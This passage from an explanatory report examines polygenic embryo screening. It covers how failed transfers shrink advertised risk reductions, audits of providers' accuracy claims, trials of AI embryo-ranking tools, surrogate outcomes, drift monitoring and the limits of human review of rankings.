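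PEStimate splits each embryo's liability into parts. One is the average of the parents' scores, which all the embryos share. Another is the embryo's own deviation from that average, which has a variance of r²/2 and is the only part that choosing by score can change. The rest comes from genetic causes the score doesn't capture, which also have a shared and an individual part, and from environment and chance. A parent's illness raises the shared parts, and therefore the starting risk of every embryo.

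The calculator lets the number of births vary. The binomial version gives each embryo the same chance of leading to a birth. The Poisson version also treats the number of embryos as uncertain, which suits couples who haven't yet begun IVF. Both versions assume the couple eventually have at least one child.

A simpler correction would be to replace the number of embryos with the average number of births. Klausner and colleagues prove that this still overstates the relative risk reduction, because each additional potential birth adds less benefit than the one before. For example, with exactly two potential births, the better one lies on average 0.564 standard deviations above the mean. If instead half of all couples have one potential birth and half have three, the average is still two, but the first group has no choice and the second gains 0.846, so the average gain is only 0.423. The overstatement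 is substantial for couples who average up to about four or five potential births, which includes most patients.

Three of the paper's four examples are the couples from the earlier trial calculation, and their benefits are easier to compare when stated in several ways. For the fourth couple, the paper plots the reduction against the number of embryos, and the last row of the table gives the model's result for five embryos.

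| Couple | Strategy | Risk without and with screening | Relative reduction | Couples screened per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parent has schizophrenia, r² of 0.07 | Lowest of four embryos on average | 7.95% to 6.43% | 19% | 66 |
| One child already has type 1 diabetes, r² of 0.25 | Lowest of five embryos | 4.45% to 2.24% | 50% | 45 |
| Infertile, worried about heart disease, r² of 0.05 | Exclude the top 10%, two potential births | 8.3% to 7.91% | 5% | 256 |
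| Healthy, worried about type 2 diabetes, r² of 0.21 | Lowest of five embryos | 19.9% to about 14.2% | 29% | 18 |

If every transfer in the last row led to a birth, the risk would fall to 10.4%, a relative reduction of 48%. Failed transfers therefore remove about 40% of the benefit. The invented couple lose a little less of it. If they work down their list until a transfer succeeds, their child's average risk is 11.4%, compared with 18% for a random choice and the 8% printed beside A.

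Expected IQ gains shrink in the same way. If half of transfers fail, the expected gain from Nucleus's model falls from 7.1 points to 5.2 with ten embryos, and from 5.4 to 3.0 with five. So even if the 19% is right, a couple with five embryos hoping for the 14 points can expect about three.

Klausner and colleagues call their results a crude approximation. They assume that every embryo has the same chance of birth, whatever its score, and they model only one disease at a time. A couple who rank embryos by a combined index would therefore have to rely on studies of adult siblings to estimate the benefit.

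### Two advertised reductions

Genomic Prediction's online calculator showed a 38% reduction in type 2 diabetes risk for couples choosing from five embryos. According to Herasight, users who hovered over the figure saw a note saying that the calculation was based on unrelated individuals. Unrelated people's scores vary more than siblings' scores, so choosing the best of five strangers gives a larger reduction than choosing the best of a couple's five embryos. Further down the page, Genomic Prediction acknowledged that IVF patients could expect "somewhat smaller" reductions.

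Herasight inferred the score's r² from the advertised 38% reduction and the stated population risk of 31%, then simulated a choice among siblings. The reduction fell to about 27%. Herasight competes with Genomic Prediction, but its interest hardly matters here because anyone can repeat the calculation. The threshold model gives an r² of about 0.09 and the same 27% reduction. Klausner and colleagues, who are academics, make the same criticism of the calculator. If half of transfers also fail, the reduction is about 16%, less than half of the advertised figure.

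Nucleus Genomics promised in October 2025 that couples with just five embryos could expect a reduction of more than 50% in common diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancers. Cordogan and colleagues give an r² of 22.9% for type 2 diabetes in what appear to be the same models. With a lifetime risk of 19.9%, that accuracy yields a reduction of 50% if every transfer leads to a birth, and about 30% if half do. A lower lifetime risk would raise the relative reduction, to 58% for a disease that affects one person in ten. The claim is therefore roughly right for diabetes if every transfer leads to a birth, as most of the field assumed until 2026, but clearly too high for couples whose transfers fail at ordinary rates.

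All of these calculations depend on the r² being right, and providers can report accuracy in ways that inflate it. Orchid's published test of its diabetes score used a model that also included people's ages. Older people are more likely to have diabetes, so part of the model's success came from age, which doesn't help choose between embryos. Herasight calculates that the result, taken at face value, would imply an r² of about 17%, while another measure that Orchid gave in a footnote implies only about 5%. For five embryos and no failed transfers, the promised reduction would be 44% with an r² of 17% and 25% with an r² of 5%. Orchid has defended including age in its Alzheimer's results, saying this matched the study it was comparing itself with. Herasight disputes how Orchid described its scores' accuracy, but does not show that the risks Orchid prints for customers are based on the higher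 figure.

### Working back from a customer's report

If a provider doesn't publish an r², a reviewer can often recover it from a single report by solving for it in the formula that turns a score into a risk.

Suppose an adult's report on high blood pressure gives a score at the 95th percentile, a population risk of 49% and a personal risk of 71%. The 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above average. With a threshold of 0.025 for a 49% population risk, the printed figure requires:

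(1.645 × r − 0.025) / √(1 − r²) = 0.553

The right-hand side is the value below which 71% of a normal distribution lies. Solving for r gives 0.333, so the report implies an r² of about 11%. If a test on people with known health finds an r² of only 0.6%, the left-hand side becomes 0.103, and the correct risk is 54%. The person's percentile hasn't changed, but their risk is now 5 points above the population's instead of 22.

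In July 2025 Herasight applied this method to Nucleus, a direct competitor that had not published tests of its scores. It used five reports that customers had agreed to share, and calculated the r² for each disease implied by each person's score, printed risk and the population risk. It then identified public scores that Nucleus appeared to be using and tested them in the UK Biobank. The median r² implied by the reports was higher than the measured r² for nearly all the diseases it compared, often by a wide margin.

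The clearest case was attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). According to the reports, the score used 12 variants, and the reported risks implied that it explained at least 4% of the variation in liability. Herasight says the best available scores use millions of variants and explain about 1%. It rebuilt the 12-variant score, tested it, and found that the predictions were statistically no better than chance. Other researchers can check this result because the 12 variants come from a published 2019 study.

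The audit's evidence on schizophrenia is weaker. The implied r² ranged from 0 to 0.05 across the five reports, although a score should have the same r² for every customer of similar ancestry. Nucleus may have calculated its risks inconsistently, or Herasight may have misunderstood what the printed numbers meant. Rounding can also cause much of the scatter for a rare disease. If a condition has a 1% lifetime risk, a person whose score is one standard deviation above average has a risk of 1.4% if r² is 0.02 and 1.5% if it is 0.05. A report rounded to the nearest half point would show 1.5% in both cases.

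On 1 August 2025, Herasight withdrew a section of its post about how Nucleus converted scores into absolute risks, saying that ambiguous wording prevented a definitive statement. The back-calculation depends on that conversion, so the withdrawal makes the implied figures less certain, but it does not affect the ADHD score's failure in the UK Biobank. The post includes Orchid's defence of its results and Herasight's response, but no reply from Nucleus. The reports were for adults, and Herasight assumed that Nucleus used the same scores for embryos because nothing on Nucleus's website suggested otherwise. Nucleus has since introduced the Origin and Vitruvian models, so the audit is evidence about what customers received up to June 2025, not what the company sells now.

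The method is more useful for the couple's appeal than the verdict on Nucleus. The couple's report gives a score and a risk for each of five embryos. If all five pairs imply an r² of about 0.21, the provider has at least used the same accuracy for every embryo, and the reviewer can compare it with the figure from sibling studies.

### Wrong risks and wrong order

*Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) quotes a warning that advertised reductions will be "large overestimates" unless companies validate their scores within families. If the couple's diabetes score turns out to have only half the stated effect among siblings, the reviewer can recompute the whole report, including the promised reduction.

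| | As printed | With half the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo A | 8% | 14% |
| Embryo B | 9.5% | 15% |
| Embryo C | 17% | 19% |
| Embryo D | 23% | 22% |
| Embryo E | 33% | 26% |
| Random choice among the five | 18% | 19% |
| Reduction if A leads to a birth | 10 points | 5 points |
| Reduction if the couple work down the list and half of transfers fail | 7 points | 3 points |

The couple should win an appeal against the printed risks, because the provider told them that A would lower their child's risk by 10 percentage points and the true figure is 5. But they would lose an appeal to rank B first on the same evidence, because halving all five scores doesn't change their order. To reverse A and B, they would need evidence that affects the two embryos' scores differently, such as a misread stretch of DNA in one of them or a better set of variant weights.

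A successful appeal against the risks could still change what the couple do. The difference between A and B shrinks from 1.4 percentage points to 0.9, so they might reasonably choose B because it looks better under the microscope. E's chance of never developing diabetes rises from 67% to 74%, which may matter to a couple who were uneasy about setting E aside. If they could have conceived without help and chose IVF only for the promised reduction, they might not have started had they known it was half as large.

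A combined index is the exception. Suppose it adds up the risks of diabetes and heart disease, and that D's risk of heart disease is 10 points lower than A's. On the printed figures, A's risk of diabetes is 15 points lower than D's, so A ranks higher. With the corrected diabetes score, A's advantage on diabetes falls to 8 points, so D ranks higher. The couple would then have grounds to contest the order as well.

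## Earlier outcomes and monitoring during the wait

Fertility clinics also use AI to rank embryos by how they look. These systems predict pregnancy, and an ultrasound shows within weeks whether a transfer has worked. Researchers have therefore been able to run the kind of randomised trial that polygenic embryo screening lacks.

### Trials of image-based ranking

Embryologists usually grade embryos under a microscope by how far they have expanded and how well formed their cells look. Vitrolife's iDAScore instead uses a neural network to turn 128 pictures of each embryo, taken as it grows in an incubator, into a score for its chance of leading to a pregnancy. The developers trained the network on 115,832 embryos from 18 clinics. Only 14,644 of these were transferred and had a recorded result, so most had no known outcome, like defendants whom judges keep in jail.

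*Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) tested iDAScore in 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. For each woman, an embryologist first chose an embryo by eye and recorded the choice. A computer then randomly assigned her to one of two groups. The clinic transferred the embryologist's choice in one group, and in the other it ran iDAScore and transferred the highest-scoring embryo. Neither the women nor their doctors knew which method had picked the embryo.

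The trial was meant to show that choosing embryos with iDAScore instead of an embryologist lowers the pregnancy rate by at most 5 percentage points, a limit the researchers set beforehand. The rate was 46.5% with iDAScore and 48.2% without it, a difference of −1.7 points (95% confidence interval −7.7 to 4.3). Because the interval extends below −5, the trial did not establish this. Choosing an embryo took 21 seconds on average with iDAScore, compared with 208 without it.

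The two methods can lead to different pregnancy rates only when they choose different embryos. In the iDAScore group, they agreed for 66% of the women, so any real difference must come from the other 34%. The overall difference of −1.7 points therefore becomes about −5 points for those women (−1.7 / 0.34), with a range of roughly −22 to 13. Likewise, the 5-point difference that the researchers were willing to accept overall would be nearly 15 points for those women.

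Vitrolife paid for the trial, and its employees helped design it and write it up, but independent organisations collected and analysed the data. The result is easier to trust because it disappointed the sponsor.

A second trial seems at first to contradict it. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Embryo Predict, Alife Health's tool for scoring a single microscope image of each embryo. The FDA's clearance file (2026) describes LOTUS, a randomised trial at seven US clinics from 2022 to 2024. It enrolled 444 women, and the main analysis covered the 283 who had an embryo transfer and at least two suitable embryos to choose from. Embryologists saw the software's score but could overrule it, and did so for 25 of the 133 women in the AI group.

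| | iDAScore trial | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the main analysis | 1,066 | 283 |
| Pregnancy rate with AI | 46.5% | 72.9% |
| Pregnancy rate without AI | 48.2% | 68.0% |
| Difference in points, with 95% range | −1.7 (−7.7 to 4.3) | +4.9 (−5.7 to 15.6) |
| Largest loss the researchers would accept | 5 points | 10 points |
| "Not much worse" by the trial's own limit? | Not shown | Shown |
| "Not much worse" by the other trial's limit? | Shown | Not shown |

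Chang (2026), in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, calls the two results divergent and recommends judging each product separately. That advice is sensible, but the opposite verdicts depend on the limits the researchers chose, as the last two rows of the table show. iDAScore would have passed with a 10-point limit, and Embryo Predict would have failed with a 5-point limit. Neither trial found that AI raises the pregnancy rate, and according to the FDA file, the data do not support such a claim for Embryo Predict.

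Alife Health also ran a study without new patients. It arranged 438 embryos that clinics had already transferred into 1,257 imaginary groups, and the software and five embryologists each picked the best embryo from each group. The software's picks had led to pregnancy 62.3% of the time, and the embryologists' picks 61.0%. Because all the embryos had been transferred, every possible pick had a known result. But each group mixed embryos from different patients. The company matched them for age, race and chromosome testing, yet women's chances of pregnancy also differ for many other reasons. The study therefore has the same weakness as testing a polygenic score on unrelated people when parents need to choose among siblings.

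More results are expected. *Noninvasive Implantation Potential vs Morphology-Based Selection in IVF Single Blastocyst Transfer* (2026) is the registration for a randomised trial with a planned enrolment of 520 patients. The trial's software combines the embryo's appearance with the result of a chromosome test on the fluid in which the embryo grew. Clinical Trials Finder lists another study of iDAScore as recruiting.

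### What a short wait buys

A trial can contradict what older records seemed to show. Studies of past patients had suggested that iDAScore ranked thawed embryos especially well. In the trial by Illingworth and colleagues, among women whose embryos had all been frozen before the first transfer, 49.5% became pregnant with iDAScore and 61.3% without it. The researchers could not explain the gap, which may be due to chance, but only the trial gave anyone a reason to investigate it.

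Outsiders can also cite trials. Queen Mary University of London's *Largest international trial of time lapse imaging systems for embryo incubation* reported that time-lapse imaging, which tools like iDAScore depend on, has no advantage over conventional methods. Birth rates in that trial were 33.7% with the imaging and 33% without it, according to Scientific American. *Obstetric and perinatal outcomes* followed the pregnancies from another trial and found similar results for mothers and babies whether or not selection software had helped choose the embryo.

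Good evidence does not necessarily change what clinics sell. *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) reports that, according to the UK fertility regulator's rating, time-lapse imaging makes no difference to results, even when combined with AI. One group of clinics nevertheless charges £995 a cycle for its own AI tool, citing its staff's studies of past patients. Most of the British clinic websites the researchers examined still showed an older, more favourable rating. In the Netherlands, clinics may not charge patients for unproven extras. A British patient who disputes the £995 can at least cite a public rating and trials of similar tools, while the invented couple have neither for their diabetes ranking.

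Some problems remain even when the wait is less than a year. The iDAScore trial began in January 2020 and its results appeared in August 2024, by which time Vitrolife had developed a second version of iDAScore. Illingworth and colleagues say that a repeat trial large enough to settle the matter would need about 7,800 women, which they call impractical.

Image-based ranking is also limited in what it could achieve. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, a review, points out that patients who keep trying eventually receive every usable embryo. A better order can bring a pregnancy sooner, but it can't raise the number of embryos able to produce a child. Polygenic embryo screening differs because a couple who want one child stop at the first success, so the order determines which of their possible children is born, and that effect lasts for the child's whole life.

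### Measurements that could stand in for adult disease

Illingworth and colleagues based their main result on pregnancies with a heartbeat after seven to nine weeks, rather than on births. This is a surrogate outcome, an earlier measurement used in place of the one that matters. The live birth rate was later found to be 39.8% with iDAScore and 43.5% without it. The gap had widened from 1.7 percentage points to nearly 4, but the conclusion was the same, so the surrogate worked reasonably well.

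For embryo ranking, a surrogate would have to bridge decades instead of months. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out the conditions under which a surrogate can replace the real outcome. The treatment must affect both of them, and the surrogate must predict the real outcome. The hardest condition to meet is that, for people with the same surrogate value, it makes no difference to the outcome whether they had the treatment:

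P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

All of the treatment's effect therefore has to pass through the surrogate. If some of it takes another route, the surrogate can mislead.

The best-known example comes from heart medicine. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose extra beats had responded to treatment. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs reduced the extra beats, which were the surrogate, but more than doubled the death rate, apparently because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

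Choosing an embryo by its score is the "treatment" in the couple's case, and a child's weight is an obvious candidate for a surrogate, since heavier people are more likely to get type 2 diabetes. A short calculation shows why it can't replace the disease. The diabetes score has an r² of 0.21, so it correlates with liability at √0.21, or 0.46. If the score's whole effect passed through childhood weight, then, for normally distributed quantities:

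0.46 = (correlation of score with weight) × (correlation of weight with liability)

Suppose childhood weight correlates with adult liability at 0.5, which is probably an overestimate. The diabetes score would then have to correlate with childhood weight at 0.92, so it would predict children's weight almost perfectly. No score comes close, and many of the variants in a diabetes score affect insulin production rather than weight. A child from embryo A could be no thinner than one from embryo E and still have a much lower risk of diabetes.

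Other childhood measurements have different strengths.

| Measurement | What it could help to test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A height score, almost directly | Children reach puberty at different ages, so the answer is clearer at 18 |
| Weight | A score for body mass index, and part of a diabetes score | It misses variants that act on insulin |
| School or cognitive tests | An IQ score | Parents who chose an embryo for its IQ score may also push the child harder |
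| Cholesterol | Part of a heart disease score | It misses risk that acts through blood pressure or clotting |
| Blood sugar | A diabetes score, especially from early adulthood | Nearly all children have normal levels |

Scores for traits such as height and IQ are the easiest to check early because a childhood measurement is an early reading of the trait itself. They are also among the most controversial, since ASRM rejects embryo selection for nonmedical traits. Disease scores are harder to check early, but type 1 diabetes is a promising exception because antibodies against the insulin-producing cells often appear in the blood years before the first symptoms. For schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, no childhood measurement is close to an adequate substitute for a diagnosis.

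In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several measurements into a surrogate index, which could capture more of the routes. For diabetes, researchers would start with a database of people followed from childhood into old age and fit a formula that predicts diabetes from their early weight, cholesterol and blood sugar. They would then apply the formula to today's children, comparing those from couples whom a trial had assigned to screening with those from couples who chose embryos without scores. The difference between the groups' average predicted risks would estimate screening's effect on diabetes decades before the actual outcomes were known. The formula would have to exclude the embryo's polygenic score, because including it would make the index show a benefit even if the score were worthless for today's children.

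Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California and found that employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate its effect over nine years. But the index works only if the early measurements together meet Prentice's condition and if they relate to the later outcome in the same way in both sets of people. For embryo ranking, the second assumption means that a given weight and blood sugar at age ten must predict the same risk for children born in 2027 as for people born in 1960. Researchers could not confirm that until those children had grown up.

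### The first screened children

Genomic Prediction announced the first baby from polygenic embryo screening in 2021, so the oldest of these children are now five or six. They are old enough for height and weight measurements and simple cognitive tests, but far too young to have developed most of the diseases covered in their parents' screening reports.

No public registry appears to follow children who were screened as embryos. National IVF registries generally record only treatments and births. A registry for screened children would need the scores of all the couple's embryos, including those still frozen, and the version of the weights that produced the scores. It would also need permission to contact the child again, first from the family and eventually from the child.

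Such a registry could be useful even while small. Suppose a height score correlates at 0.3 with children's height after researchers allow for the parents' height. If parents had chosen embryos without regard to height, about 85 children would usually be enough to detect the correlation. If every child came from the embryo with the highest height score out of five, researchers would need about 180 because the children's scores would be more alike. Genomic Prediction alone had served a few hundred couples by 2024.

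A positive result would help answer the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics' objection that the adults in the databases were not conceived through IVF, but it would not validate the couple's diabetes score. It would cover every step from biopsy to growing child, whereas a DNA comparison at birth checks only whether the embryo's DNA was read correctly. A registry could also record whether parents who expect a healthy child take fewer precautions.

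### Watching a model before the outcomes arrive

The couple's provider could also monitor its model while it waits for outcomes. The main danger is concept drift, a change over time in how inputs relate to outcomes. Solozobov tested how much of this drift a bank could detect before customers report fraud.

The experiment used 590,540 online payments from a public dataset. The payments covered 182 days, and 3.5% of them were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and divided most of the rest into five 30-day windows. In every window, three monitors compared the new payments with the early ones. They tracked the model's scores, 52 of the inputs (such as the amount and the type of card) and the model's uncertainty. None used information about which payments were fraudulent. Solozobov then altered the data in three ways.

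| Change to the data | Windows in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three inputs, fraud records untouched | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in the inputs and changed fraud records | 5 of 5 |
| Fraudulent payments relabelled as genuine, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 |

In the last version, Solozobov relabelled more fraudulent payments as legitimate in each window, until only 0.2% of payments in the final one counted as fraud. The monitors gave the same readings as on the original data. Solozobov also calculated a score from 0 to 1 for how well the available evidence supported continued use of the model. In the final window, this score was 0.008 when calculated from the true records, while the estimate from the monitors was 0.294.

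A separate simulation covered waits of 30 to 180 days without new fraud reports. Without drift, the evidence score fell from 0.51 at day 30 to 0.04 at day 180. When the relation between inputs and fraud also changed, the score was 0.24 at day 60, compared with 0.42 without drift. These declines follow largely from the simulation's assumptions. One formula reduces the freshness of the evidence by 2% a day, so it halves about every 35 days. That rate may suit card fraud, but it would make evidence about a diabetes score worthless within a year, which is far too soon for a disease whose biology changes slowly.

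The monitors detected every change to the inputs, but the noise was strong, so this is little evidence that they would detect subtler changes. They were certain to miss the third change because they did not use the records that Solozobov altered. A larger dataset would have given the same result.

### Why better monitoring cannot remove the limit

Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. The probability of seeing a particular pair is:

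P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes which inputs arrive and how often. P(y | x) describes how likely each outcome is for a given input, and concept drift is a change in P(y | x). A monitor without outcomes can use only x and values calculated from x, such as the model's scores. If P(x) stays the same, the distribution of those values also stays the same, however much P(y | x) has changed.

Suppose a laboratory in 2035 receives embryos with the same mix of variants as today. People might still eat and live much as they do now, or nearly everyone might take effective weight-loss drugs, as in the earlier example, in which case the diabetes score would predict much less. The DNA files, scores and printed risks would be identical either way, so no algorithm could use them to determine which had happened.

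Solozobov discusses methods that try to get around this, such as monitoring several models for disagreement. They can work when the drift shows up in the inputs, or when one of the models has newer outcomes in its training data. But if neither the models nor their inputs change, the models will disagree as often as before.

A company that ranks embryos would still benefit from monitoring inputs, which could reveal that its customers now come from populations in which its scores are less accurate, or that new laboratory equipment misses more variants. But the frequencies of common variants barely change from one generation to the next, while diets, medicines and methods of diagnosis can change a great deal. Input monitoring therefore cannot detect the most likely kind of drift for scores trained on people born between the 1930s and about 1970.

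Only new outcomes can reveal whether the score has begun to fail, but they need not come from the screened children. A provider can repeat its sibling test every few years as younger people reach the age of diagnosis. People who turn 45 in 2026 were born in 1981, 46 years before a child from embryo A would be born in 2027. People who turn 45 in 2050 were born in 2005, only 22 years before that child. If the score had begun to fail in that generation, the provider could warn the family while the child was in their early twenties. That would be too late to choose another embryo, but early enough for the child to stop relying on a low predicted risk and have their blood sugar checked.

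Fraud is only an analogy. Thieves adapt to a bank's model, but an embryo's DNA doesn't adapt to its score, so drift in a diabetes score will probably be slower. Some of that drift will change everyone's risk without changing the order of the embryos. But a bank can use the first fraud reports to estimate how many more will come. Early cases are a poorer guide in diabetes, because people who develop type 2 diabetes at 20 may differ genetically from those who develop it at 60.

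Someone also has to be responsible for the monitoring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who check single results as they appear, people who watch a system's performance over many cases, and people who enforce rules and contracts. A genetic counsellor who goes through the couple's report is checking a single result and cannot notice drift in the system's performance. Watching for drift falls to the provider's own scientists, and no US regulator requires them to do it for embryo rankings.

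If the couple's provider answers their appeal by saying its monitoring has found no drift, the reviewer should ask whether the monitoring used any outcomes. If it did, the useful details are the date of the last test, the birth years of the people in it, and how many of them had developed diabetes. If it used only DNA and scores, it would have reported no drift even if the score had stopped working.

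## When a second opinion gives a different ranking

The invented couple send their embryos' DNA data to a second company. They don't need a new biopsy because they can reuse the data they have, as Nucleus's customers could with their data from Genomic Prediction. The second company ranks C first, A second and E last. Neither company knows how any of the five embryos would turn out.

Random error could explain the different ranking, because both companies estimated their variant weights from a limited number of people. The companies may also have used different data or methods, or ranked the embryos for different diseases or traits. WAER (2026), a US public radio station, reports that Orchid calculates only health risks, while Herasight also predicts traits such as IQ. Larger studies can reduce random error, and a test on siblings can show which of two models predicts better, but no study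 can determine how much each disease should matter to the couple.

### How uncertain one embryo's score is

If researchers repeated an association study with different volunteers, they would get slightly different weights. Bayesian methods can measure how much this affects a person's score. They produce many sets of weights compatible with the data, and researchers score the same person with each set. The range that contains 95% of those scores is the person's 95% credible interval.

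In 2022 researchers calculated intervals around individual people's scores for 13 traits in 291,273 UK Biobank participants. Among people whose scores were in the top tenth, on average only 0.8% had an interval that fell entirely within the top tenth. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of individual level uncertainty of lung cancer polygenic risk score (PRS)*, found that the corresponding share was 16.8% with one lung cancer score and zero with another, Bayesian score.

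These results are less damaging to embryo ranking than they look, because the test sorts people into tenths, while parents compare embryos with each other. Someone at the 91st percentile would need an extremely narrow interval to pass. Siblings also share much of their DNA, and where two embryos inherited the same stretch, any error in its weights cancels out of the comparison.

A rough calculation shows what remains. Suppose perfect weights for the same variants would explain 35% of the differences in liability, whereas the provider's weights explain 21%. The other 14% is then lost to errors in the weights. For two siblings, the difference that the score misses also has a variance of about 0.14, or a standard deviation of 0.374 liability units. If the provider has already shrunk its weights to allow for error, as good methods do, the chance that B's genetic risk is really lower than A's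 is:

Φ(−0.08 / 0.374) = 42%

The chance is 14% for C and 1% for E. The couple's first report lists A above B as if the order were known, when the odds are only 58 to 42.

This uncertainty doesn't make A's printed risk of 8% wrong. Researchers measured the r² of 0.21 using the imperfect weights, so the formula already includes the weights' errors with the unknown causes of diabetes. But A's risk and its place in the ranking could both change a lot when someone improves the weights.

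### Two scores for the same embryos

The formula for sibling hit rates, 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π, also gives the share of sibling pairs that two scores rank in the same order, where ρ is now the correlation between the scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the scores agree on the order of 67% of pairs, and with 0.8, about 80%.

Those figures are for random pairs. For a particular pair, the chance of a reversal also depends on the gap between the two embryos. If the first score puts them d standard deviations apart, the chance that the second score reverses their order is Φ(−ρd / √(1 − ρ²)). The gap d is 0.17 between A and B, 0.87 between A and C, and 1.85 between A and E.

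| Correlation between the scores | Random pairs in the same order | Second score puts B ahead of A | Second score puts C ahead of A | Second score puts E ahead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 46% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.65 | 73% | 44% | 23% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 41% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 36% | 4% | less than 0.01% |

The couple's second report is therefore unremarkable. Two competent companies whose scores correlate at 0.65 would disagree about the order of A and C nearly a quarter of the time. If the second report had put E first, the couple would have had good reason to suspect a mistake.

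No published study appears to have sent the same embryos to several companies, but researchers have compared scores on the same adults. In 2024 a team at Penn Medicine tested 48 scores for coronary artery disease on more than 260,000 people. Across the population, 46 of the scores predicted about equally well. Yet 20% of participants were in the highest 5% of risk on one score and the lowest 5% on another.

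That figure exaggerates the conflict a couple with two reports would face, because each participant had dozens of chances to get an extreme result. An earlier version of the analysis measured agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect) and found 0.35 across all 48 scores, but 0.65 between the two best. If 0.65 is the correlation between two normally distributed scores, the two scores would place fewer than one person in 100,000 at opposite extremes, but would still order more than a quarter of sibling pairs differently.

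Accuracy figures often can't show which score to believe. *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank* (Clifton, Collister and colleagues, 2022) compared an older and a newer score for each of breast cancer, high blood pressure and dementia. The two scores for each condition were almost equally accurate, although at least 20% of the variants in the older one had no match or close substitute in the newer one.

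Agreement can be much lower. *Benchmarking multi-ancestry prostate cancer polygenic risk scores in a real-world cohort* reports an average correlation of 0.27 among 206 scores. At that correlation, two typical scores would rank only 59% of sibling pairs in the same order. But many of those scores were built for different populations, and a competent provider would not use them interchangeably.

When one score is known to be better, a different ranking from the other may be little reason to doubt it. By Herasight's calculation, Orchid's diabetes score has an r² of about 0.05. If the couple's first score, with an r² of 0.21, already captures everything that a score like Orchid's can detect, the correlation between the two would be √(0.05 / 0.21), or 0.49. They would then order about a third of pairs differently even if neither company had made an error. In that case, the couple should keep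 the first ranking rather than average the two. They need published tests of both scores to make that choice.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

If the second company had also put A first, the couple would probably have felt reassured. How reassured they should have been would depend on where the two companies got their data.

*Benchmarking Alzheimer's disease prediction* compared several ways of building a score for the disease in two groups of research volunteers. When two scores differed only in the reference panel, their correlation was above 0.90. When they came from different association studies, the correlation fell as low as 0.22 in one group and 0.30 in the other. Much of the agreement between scores can therefore come from shared data. If an association study overestimates a variant's effect by chance, every score built from it will tend to repeat the error.

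Suppose again that perfect weights would explain 35% of liability and that each of two scores explains 21%. Each score then ranks 78% of sibling pairs correctly by genetic liability.

| | Errors are independent | Errors are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that both scores order alike | 70% | 100% |
| Share of those pairs in the right order | 90% | 78% |

If two scores had identical errors, they would agree perfectly and the couple would learn nothing from the agreement. The errors in real scores fall somewhere between identical and independent, since most companies use some of the same large biobanks. Concept drift could also make scores wrong at the same time, even if they came from separate biobanks.

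A reviewer should therefore ask which association studies went into each score before treating the second as confirmation of the first. If the data barely overlap, the reviewer can combine the scores. In the example with independent errors, the best combination would explain about 26% of liability instead of 21%. When two models disagree, combining them can sometimes give a better ranking than either company supplied, and researchers can test the combined score on adult siblings.

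### What a human reviewer can add

The couple might prefer to ask a person, such as a genetic counsellor or a doctor. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement and Klein for studying skilled firefighters and nurses, but they agreed on two conditions. However confident the expert is, the situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback on past judgements.

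An embryologist who chooses embryos by eye can learn within weeks whether a transfer led to a pregnancy, but a counsellor who has discussed a thousand diabetes rankings has never learned whether any of them was right. That experience may make the counsellor good at explaining rankings to worried parents, but no one can learn from it how to tell that C is a better choice than A.

Experiments give little evidence that human review generally improves an algorithm's answers. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. People tended to improve the result when they were better than the AI at the task, and to make it worse when the AI was better. The experiments are from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the second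 situation is probably more common now.

Bail decisions show how much individual reviewers can differ. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. The researchers could identify the better judges because they had records of what released defendants did. Nobody could identify the best genetic counsellors this way before the 2070s.

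*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise an error, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job well. In the study's workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 exam answers. Many checked the answers one at a time and found this ineffective and frustrating. These small design workshops did not test accuracy. The participants at least had a model solution to compare with the marks, while a counsellor checking the order of A and C has nothing comparable.

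A reviewer may also defer to the computer. Psychologists call this automation bias, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee those systems stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the bias is hard to prove in practice, because often nobody knows what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. If a counsellor approves the couple's ranking, the approval could reflect careful thought or none. One partial safeguard is to have the reviewer record an opinion before seeing the company's ranking, as the embryologists in the iDAScore trial did.

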